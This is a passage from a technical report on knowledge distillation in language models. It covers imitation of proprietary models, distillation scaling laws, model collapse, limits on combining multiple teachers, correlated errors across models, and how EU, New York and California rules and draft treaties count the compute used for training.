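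### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

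A test of factual knowledge, Natural Questions, gave a very different picture. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Imitation data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad mixture made both models worse, while the narrow set closed 36% and 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. The broad mixture did teach style, however. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, the imitator 81%, and ChatGPT on a second attempt 83%. Raters without expert knowledge probably took the confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

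Gudibande and colleagues argue that imitation data a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not supply the missing knowledge. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. They also consider students trained by imitation "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy.

Later work on reasoning models had more success, for reasons that fit these results. The teachers write out their working, so the student gets a method as well as an answer. Developers concentrate on subjects such as mathematics, where they can discard wrong solutions, and they start from much stronger base models. The Merge-of-Thought students improved at competition mathematics after training on solutions to only 200 problems. The upper bound is not absolute. One SD-OPD student beat its larger teacher on average, though the student probably had some of the skill already.

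### A scaling law for distillation

The imitation study varied the student and its data but used only one teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, also varied the teacher, to predict a student's performance before training it. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from soft labels, on text their teachers had not trained on.

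The experiments came in three groups. In one, six fixed teachers taught students of many sizes, with the same few compute budgets for each teacher. In another, four fixed students learned from teachers that divided a compute budget differently between size and training data. The last group paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and varied how long the students trained. Busbridge and colleagues then fitted a formula to 697 results:

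$$L_S = L_T + G\,H, \qquad H = \left(A N_S^{-\alpha} + B D_S^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad G = L_T^{-c_0}\left(1 + r^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on real text. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens, and $r = L_T/(d_1\tilde L_S)$ is the ratio of the teacher's loss to $d_1$ times that loss. The fitted constants are $c_0 = 2.549$, $c_1 = 522.6$, $d_1 = 1.315$, $f_1 = 0.090$, $A = 2243$, $B = 24181$, $\alpha = 0.321$, $\beta = 0.637$ and $\gamma = 0.764$.

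The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying, $GH$. The penalty shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more tokens, but grows as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

Take a student with 198 million parameters that trains on 128 billion tokens. Ordinary training would give it a loss of about 2.48. With these constants, the formula gives approximately:

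| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.61 |
| 2.4 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 2.47 |
| 1.9 | 2.48 |

The best teacher for this student has a loss of about 2.2. A teacher with a loss of 1.9 predicts text much better, but the student does no better with it than with ordinary training. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The effect here is about as large as the formula's typical error of 1%, but Busbridge and colleagues also observed it directly in the students they trained.

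One explanation for the gap uses a simple model in which each network adds up a limited number of patterns, and the sum of their squared strengths is also limited. Suppose that sum can be at most 2, the right answer consists of four patterns, each at strength 1, and the student can represent only the first two.

- A teacher that knows the first two patterns uses both at full strength. Its squared error is 2, from the two missing patterns, and the student copies it exactly.
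- A teacher that knows all four has to reduce each to a strength of 0.71. Its squared error falls to 0.34, but its student copies the first two patterns at the reduced strength, and the student's error rises to 2.17.

The better teacher has used part of its capacity for things the student cannot learn. This is only an analogy, because real networks have no such explicit limit on strength. But it fits the measured KL divergence between student and teacher, which always grew as the teacher improved.

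### When distillation beats ordinary training

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as having it predict that token, so an existing teacher of the student's size adds about a third to the compute needed to train the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the teacher already exists, distillation often reaches a given loss with less compute than ordinary training. They estimate that it takes about three-quarters of the compute to bring a student of 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4, and about half to bring one of 10 billion to a loss of 2.2. They say these estimates include the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts their main results, so the savings probably apply only to existing teachers.

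Distillation loses its advantage over ordinary training in two cases. If a developer has to train the teacher and uses it for only one student, ordinary training is always the better use of the compute. With enough tokens, ordinary training also catches up even when the teacher requires no extra compute, and the number of tokens needed increases with the student's size. With unlimited data, a student with the ideal teacher reaches the same loss as an ordinary model of its size, and a student with any other teacher does worse.

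These results are for students that predict web text and are trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect the broad findings to hold for students trained on text the teacher generated, such as the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test this.

### A limited window for beating a weaker teacher

Some of the larger students trained by Busbridge and colleagues predicted text better than their teachers, a case of weak-to-strong generalization. The fitted formula cannot reproduce this, because its penalty for imperfect copying is always positive. They studied the effect separately by varying the student's training data from 8 to 512 billion tokens. The larger student's loss fell below its teacher's with a moderate amount of data, then rose with more data and eventually matched the teacher's.

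The student ends up level with its teacher because the teacher's predictions are its only target and it is large enough to represent everything the teacher does, including the mistakes. With enough predictions to train on, it becomes a copy of the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues do not explain why the student is ahead of the teacher before that point. One reason, suggested by the theory of early stopping, could be that a student learns simple and mostly correct patterns before it learns its teacher's particular errors.

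Adding the true next tokens to the loss changes where the student ends up. If the teacher's predictions have weight $\alpha$ and the true tokens $1-\alpha$, a student with unlimited data and capacity learns

$$p_S = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{true}} + \alpha\,p_T$$

Suppose the right probability for a token is 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the student settles at 0.7 and remains more accurate than its teacher however long it trains. But with unlimited data, training without the teacher would reach 0.8, so the teacher can help only while data or compute is limited.

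In their pretraining experiments, Lu and Liu used this mixed loss to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The next table shows average accuracy on 15 tests for six of the teachers. Without a teacher, the student scored 40.1%. Its other scores are approximate because Lu and Liu report relative gains.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher | Student |
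|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | 34.9% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 39.9% | 40.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 42.7% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 46.6% | 41.2% |

A student can therefore improve on ordinary training without a strong teacher. A model less than half the student's size, trained on fewer tokens, raised the student's score by about half a point. But the student beat only teachers that were no better than it already was, and most of its lead over the weak ones came from its own training. The stronger teachers helped more but still outscored it. The capacity gap also appears here, since the 8-billion-parameter teacher helped less after 300 billion training tokens than after 30 billion.

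The best weight on a teacher depends on its quality. The weakest teachers worked best at 0.2, and the strong ones mostly at 0.5 to 1.0. A large student also gains less from small teachers. When Lu and Liu trained an 8-billion-parameter student with three smaller teachers, all on 50 billion tokens, it became 0.6% to 3.2% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.4% to 4.8% better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

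The two studies differ on how to choose a teacher. For text like the training data, Lu and Liu agree that a teacher's loss is enough to predict how much that teacher will help. But on unfamiliar text, small teachers trained on more tokens sometimes helped more than large teachers with a lower loss.

### Model collapse

When each student in a chain learns only from text written by the one before it, its mistakes pass to all the later students. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. Rare events disappear from the output first, and eventually it may have little variety left. The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample, but models can also lose information because they cannot represent the original data exactly or because training does not find the best fit.

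Finite samples are enough to cause collapse even in a very simple model. Suppose the model is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. We draw $M$ numbers from it, use their mean and variance for the next model, and repeat. The variance changes by a random factor each time:

$$\sigma_{n+1}^2 = F_n\,\sigma_n^2$$

$F_n$ is 1 on average, but a product of such factors tends to shrink. If a variance first rises by 50% and then falls by 50%, it ends at 75% of its original value. For large samples, the typical spread after $n$ generations is about

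$$\sigma_n \approx \sigma_0\, e^{-n/(2(M-1))}$$

With 101 numbers per sample, the spread typically halves in about 140 generations. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off and nothing corrects the error. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with certainty, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

Larger samples slow the process down. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the spread of a Gaussian vanishes after a number of rounds roughly equal to the sample size. For text, once a word is missing from a sample, the next model cannot learn it, and the time before a word disappears is about proportional to how often it occurred in the original.

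Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 115 to 34. They then fine-tuned a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. When the later rounds included no original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round kept 10% of the original text, it rose only slightly.

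Born-again networks also learn from their predecessors, but they avoid this because every generation trains on the original pictures and the teacher supplies only new labels.

### Keeping real data

One remedy for model collapse is to keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the training set with the latest model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that prevented collapse did not have to come from people.

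For linear models, they prove that the error stays bounded. In generation $i$ the newest batch makes up $1/i$ of the data, so its random errors are scaled by $1/i$ and add $1/i^2$ to the squared error. These terms never sum to more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data in each generation | After 10 generations | In the long run |
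|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 | Grows steadily |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | About 2.9 | Grows slowly without limit |
| Original data and all output so far | At most 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

Keeping the data works less well for some models. In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on a much smaller set of pictures, in which quality fell quickly even though the originals stayed in the training set.

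### Filtering with a verifier

A verifier can prevent collapse even when later rounds use no real data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but when a verifier rejected poor images, they became about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 originals.

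The verifier adds outside information, but its accuracy limits how much the student can improve. Yi and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, repeated filtering moves the student towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2 and the verifier accepts points that fit a slope of about 2.2. A model that starts with a slope of 3 improves until it settles near 2.2. A model that starts at 1.5 improves until it reaches 2, then gets worse as it continues towards 2.2. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets there but not where it settles.

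### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about how well real data protect against model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

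Part of the disagreement is over the word "collapse". In their proofs, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only for an error that grows without limit. Strong model collapse means the error stops falling as the dataset grows. Both results can be true of the same model, because its error might stay bounded but never fall to the level clean data would allow.

The practical advice has changed little. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stable training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls human data the standard safeguard and adds that models trained on only a few synthetic sources are more fragile than those trained on many.

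Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, studied developers who each train on some private data and on text that everyone's models have published. A model can learn concepts this way that its own data lacked, so the first exchanges may help. But if the models keep learning from one another, they also become more alike on the tasks they share, which leaves them with less to learn from one another.

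## Where the gains come from and what limits them

Students that combine several AI teachers can beat the best of them, but mostly by three points or less. Larger gains usually came from another source, such as the student's own pretraining. The teachers' knowledge is rarely the first limit, because on many tests at least one model answers correctly. It is harder to tell which model is right and to remove the mistakes that most of them share.

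### The nine cases compared

The table gives one of the stronger results from each case. The last column compares the student with the standard named beside it.

| Teachers | Student | What else went into the student | Highest standard passed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models trained on the same small text | Baby Llama, smaller than both | True next tokens | Ensemble; best teacher per task on average | +2.2 and +1.9 points |
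| SigLIP2, DINOv3 and SAM3 | C-RADIOv4, an image encoder | Unlabelled pictures | Best teacher per task, on three of seven tests | +0.2 to +1.9 points |
| Chess players rated up to 1000 | ChessFormer 1000 | Nothing | Best single teacher | At least 450 rating points |
| One small language model | A larger language model | Its own pretraining | All five, since there is only one teacher | +3.3 points |
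| Several boosted 3-billion-parameter models | A 7-billion-parameter model | Its own pretraining; true labels for half the questions | Ensemble | +1.0 to +2.9 points |
| Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT | FuseLLM, a copy of Llama-2 | 1.8 billion tokens of real text | Best single teacher | +1.3 points |
| Specialist copies of the student | MiMo-V2-Flash | A check of finished answers | Best teacher per task, narrowly | +0.1 points on seven tests |
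| Two specialist copies of the student | ExOPD student | A target beyond the teachers | Best teacher per task | +1.7 (mathematics), +0.8 (coding) |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | Its own pretraining | None | 4 points below ChatGPT |

Baby Llama is an exception among students of similar networks, most of which beat the individual members but not the ensemble.

The two students of weak supervisors were larger than their teachers and had learned much of the task in pretraining, so they could answer questions that no teacher could. Their wins are therefore weak evidence about what combining teachers can do. MiMo-V2-Flash's teachers gained their skills from rewards, and distillation mainly combined those skills in one student. The ExOPD student surpassed its teachers, but a student trained by only one of them did just as well.

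Combining teachers most likely explains the gains of FuseLLM, ChessFormer and some of the students distilled from ensembles and image encoders. Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer is the clearest case because it learned only from its teachers' games, though playing at a low temperature gave it an advantage over those players.

### Six sources of gain and their ceilings

Averaging or voting can cancel mistakes that differ between teachers, but not those that most of them share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a ceiling for every method that outputs one of the models' own answers. If all the models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of the questions, then

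$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \beta$$

Under this standard, an example counts as correct if at least one teacher gets it right. A student trained on averaged soft labels can in principle exceed it, because the average can favour an answer that no teacher ranked first.

Pooling specialities can reach the same ceiling if the student learns from the right teacher on every question. The ceiling leaves plenty of room, as Chen's tests of current models show:

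| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |

Some of that room comes from luck, particularly on multiple-choice questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, every model got 10 of them wrong.

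It is also hard to know which model to trust. Chen tried four routers on a mixture of easier tests, and the best captured 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. One router, a language model that read a summary of each model's strengths, chose the same model every time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap on legal questions. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, but the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote scored 84.3%. A developer who has true labels for the training questions can check which teacher was right, as He and colleagues did, but the student must then generalize to new questions.

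How much the student can absorb also limits the gains. *Train4Merge* (2026) compares two sets of specialists in agent tasks, reasoning and perception, each merged into a student by on-policy distillation. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning averaged 58.4 in their own subjects, and their student averaged 60.0. Specialists fine-tuned on written examples were better, at 59.9, but their student reached only 59.0. The first student beat the best teacher for each task by an average of 1.6 points, a clearer win than MiMo-V2-Flash's. Both students' scores come from the best point in training, so they are probably inflated. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) also describes students that struggled to learn from fine-tuned specialists, in medicine and tool use. Merging the specialists' weight changes into the student before distillation helped considerably.

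Teachers alone can give a student answers that none of them has only if the student combines facts from different teachers. In the invented world of Abreu and colleagues, the student needed worked examples of the same kind of question to do this. Its score rose steadily as the researchers added examples, but the experts could supply only a limited number. Abreu and colleagues note that their three modes do not cover the discovery of new skills.

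For a student that draws on its own pretraining, the usual estimate of the ceiling is the performance of the same model trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues argue that the actual ceiling is about three points higher in their experiments, because the student could also learn things that its supervisor knew and it did not.

Extrapolation has no fixed upper limit, but it helps only where the teacher's training moved probabilities in the right direction. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on larger models or a wider range of teachers.

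True labels and verifiers are the only source of gains that does not depend on what any model has already learned. A verifier's accuracy limits the gains it can provide, and it can reward a correct answer only if the student sometimes produces one. True labels can also make teachers less useful. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) reports that distillation's advantage is largest when training data are scarce and shrinks as the data grow, since the student can learn much of the same material directly from the data.

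### Whether distillation can only recombine

The data processing inequality is correct, but it does not imply that a student cannot surpass its teachers. A common argument uses it to reach that conclusion, on the grounds that copying adds no information.

Let $X$ be the truth about some set of questions, $T$ the teachers' outputs, $D$ the other training data and $Z_0$ the student's starting weights. Training turns these into a finished student, $Z$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The inequality states that

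$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;\,T, D, Z_0)$$

In plain words, the student cannot contain more information about the truth than its teachers, its data and its starting weights contain together. Training adds only calculation and random numbers, and neither depends on the truth in any other way. Writing $W$ for the three sources together, a short proof in Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, gives the exact difference:

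$$I(X;Z) = I(X;W) - I(X;W \mid Z)$$

The last term is whatever the sources contain about the truth that the student failed to keep.

This limits the student to the total information in its sources, which can be more than the best teacher has. Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. One teacher's answer contains 0.12 bits of information about the truth, and the three answers together contain 0.31. A student that learns the majority answer is right 78.4% of the time, and its answer contains 0.25 bits. The student is therefore more accurate than every teacher, even though its answer contains less information than the three teachers' answers combined.

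The inequality also does not account for the computation needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain much information about an opponent's plans but teach nothing to a reader who cannot decrypt them. Decryption adds no information in the sense of the inequality, yet it can "create usable information".

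Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop this idea for learners with limited computing power. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t}\left(|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(D)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_t$ contains the programs that run within a computing budget $t$, and $|P|$ is a program's length in bits. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner. Unlike ordinary information, both can increase when a fixed program transforms the data.

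They demonstrated this with three simple rules for updating a row of 64 black or white cells. For each rule, a language model received a random starting row and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row and a few lines of code determine the answer. Under one rule, the model learned the pattern almost at once, so there was little structure to extract. Under another, it made no progress because the result looked random. Under the third, it kept improving throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. Computation can therefore create something to learn, but does not always do so.

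A learner may even acquire a skill that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues had a program write sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and showed the model only part of the table. To predict the sequences well, the model had to learn to estimate the missing entries from the symbols it had already read, and it did. The program had the full table, so it never needed to estimate anything. Neither experiment used a trained AI model as the teacher. High epiplexity also does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

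The inequality does rule out some gains. If nobody has measured the melting point of a new compound, and the student's sources contain no evidence about it, the student can only guess. In mathematics and chess, however, the axioms or rules determine the right answer, so a student that knows them needs more computation, not more information. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. The claim that distillation can only recombine is therefore much stronger for facts about the world than for reasoning.

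A verifier extends the limit. If $S$ stands for the results of its checks, the bound becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;W) + I(X;S \mid W)$$

where the new term is what the checks reveal beyond the other sources. Li and colleagues argue that repeated training on a model's own output can add information only if this term is positive. They describe a model that judged chatbot replies against standards it inferred for itself, and that trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. Although the replies stayed the same, it accepted fewer each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them. In mathematics, even a proof checker adds no information in the strict sense, because the axioms already determine its verdicts. It saves the student computation that it could not otherwise afford.

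### How soon extra teachers stop helping

The information in several teachers adds up quickly only if their mistakes differ. If all the teachers' errors have the same variance and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $n$ teachers leaves a share $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$ of that variance, as with the weak supervisors of Li and Cai. The average is therefore as steady as an average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

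independent ones. The table gives this effective number for two correlations.

| Teachers | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.39$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.39, five teachers cut the variance to 51% of its original size and nine cut it to 46%, but adding more teachers cannot bring it below 39%. A bias in the same direction in every teacher would remain in full.

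The value 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answers came from 100 people per question. A majority vote of the nine scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best model's 71.8%, while voters with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable judges, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

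Better ways of combining the answers cannot remove the problem entirely. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a limit for yes-or-no questions when all models have the same accuracy $\alpha$ and their errors follow a standard statistical model. With unlimited models and the best possible rule for combining them, the error is still

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{latent}}}}\right)$$

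where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The latent correlation describes how far the models find the same questions hard, and it is usually higher than the correlation between their recorded errors. For models that are 80% accurate, the highest possible accuracy is 97% at a latent correlation of 0.2 and 88% at 0.5. At 0.78, the value Chen measured on competition mathematics, it is only 83%.

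### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

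More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with about five points more agreement, while having the same developer added only two. On the Hugging Face collection, having the same developer added nearly seven points, compared with about one for accuracy.

This agrees with the trend Goel and colleagues found across 130 models. They compared models of similar ability from different developers, so that distillation within one company would not explain the likeness. Harder questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and preliminary results suggest that changing the network's architecture may not be enough to avoid it. Both 2025 studies compare existing models at one point in time, so they show that more capable models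 are more alike, not that training a particular model further will make it more like the others.

Choosing teachers from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that both accept is

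$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each misjudge 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share they both misjudge from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues observed the same fall in correlation when they paired models across families instead of within them, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap depends on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate teacher can help more than one that differs more from the others.

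Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen's 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems, whereas their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Probably a few problems are beyond every current model, and adding similar teachers would not help a student solve them.

Combining different models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 in the repeated answers, and the mixed group's vote scored 2.7 points higher on average. When Chen combined three models without matching their accuracy, their vote scored an average of 10 points below the best of the three on the harder test.

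## Computing cost and how limits on training count it

Training a student on text from many small models can take far less computing than training those models did. Existing rules and proposals count the student's training but not its teachers'. In the example below, including the teachers' training would make the total eleven times larger. Researchers disagree about how much distillation weakens limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

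### What a student of ten small models costs

To predict one token, a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on that token takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter. For a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens, this gives

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6PD, \qquad C_{\text{write}} \approx 2PD$$

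If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Qwen3-30B-A3B does, $P$ is the number it uses.

Suppose ten teachers, each with 10 billion parameters, are trained on 10 trillion tokens apiece. They then together generate a trillion tokens of text, and a student with 100 billion parameters is trained on that text from random weights. The costs in the table assume about 7 million dollars for $10^{25}$ operations, an estimate from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

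| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the ten teachers | $10 \times 6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{13}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | 4,200,000 |
| Writing the text | $2 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 14,000 |
| Training the student | $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{12}$ | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 420,000 |
| Total | | $6.62 \times 10^{24}$ | 4,634,000 |

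A rule that counted only the last training run would record $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 9% of the total. Nearly all the rest went into training the teachers.

Generating the text takes little computation here because a single small teacher generates each token. If all ten teachers scored every token to produce averaged soft labels, the scoring would take $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a third as much as training the student. Filtering also adds computation. If a developer kept only one token in ten, the teachers would need to generate 10 trillion tokens, which also takes $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

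How much of the teachers' training compute counts toward one student depends partly on the accounting method. If a hundred students learned from the same ten teachers and the compute were split equally, each student's share would be $6 \times 10^{22}$. A developer who uses existing models as teachers spends no further compute training them, and this is the case in which distillation can take less compute than ordinary training.

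Many language-model students are pretrained before they learn from their teachers. If the student in the example had first trained on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, this pretraining would have taken $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, as much as all ten teachers together. The European and US rules count the student's pretraining in full.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The total is cumulative, and a recital to the Act lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities that count towards it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate it.

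| Use of compute | Included in the total |
|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes |
| Writing training text that is not public | Yes, including text the developer discards |
| Writing training text that is public | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the student | Yes |
| Training the teachers | No |
| Training reward models | No |

When counting training compute, the Commission excludes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", which means the teachers' training. This exclusion also covers self-distillation. The Commission gives no reason for it, but it excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic text because developers may be unable to tell that text apart from other public text.

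In the example, the Commission's method would give a total of $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ if the teachers' text stayed private and $6 \times 10^{23}$ if it was public. Including the teachers' training would still leave the total below the $10^{25}$ threshold. If every stage took twice as much compute, the total including the teachers' training would pass the threshold at $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, while the Commission's method would give only $1.2 \times 10^{24}$.

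The guidelines do not cover a teacher that scores existing text instead of writing new text, as in distillation from soft labels. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so the scoring probably counts. The Commission may change its list as the technology develops. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

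The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute. A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The student in the example would exceed it, so its developer would probably have to document the model and adopt a copyright policy.

### New York and California

As first passed, New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. It also covered models "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to one of these if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded 5 million dollars, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the definition of distillation as using a larger model, or its output, "to train a smaller model with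 similar capabilities".

That definition fits a small copy of one frontier model, but it would not have covered the student in the example. That student is ten times larger than each of its teachers, none of the teachers is a frontier model, and the student costs well under 5 million dollars to train.

An amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed both the distillation provision and the cost threshold, bringing the definition of a frontier model close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

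California's SB 53 also has a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The total covers the model's first training and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning a model on its teachers' answers would therefore count. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the definition has no separate category for distilled models. Orrick's list doesn't include training the teachers or generating the synthetic text, so both probably fall outside the total, though the treatment of synthetic text is less clear than under the European guidelines.

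The difference does not affect the example, because its full total is only about a fifteenth of the threshold. California can also revise the law's scope. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's technology department recommends changes in an annual report to the legislature.

### Drafts of an international halt

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets much lower limits, and it bans training above them instead of adding safety duties. No government has adopted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of such an agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti helped write, also proposes banning training above a set amount of compute.

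Scher and colleagues apply their limits to each training run, which they define as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Generating text does not change a model's parameters, so it is not part of a run. Training each teacher counts as a separate run.

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
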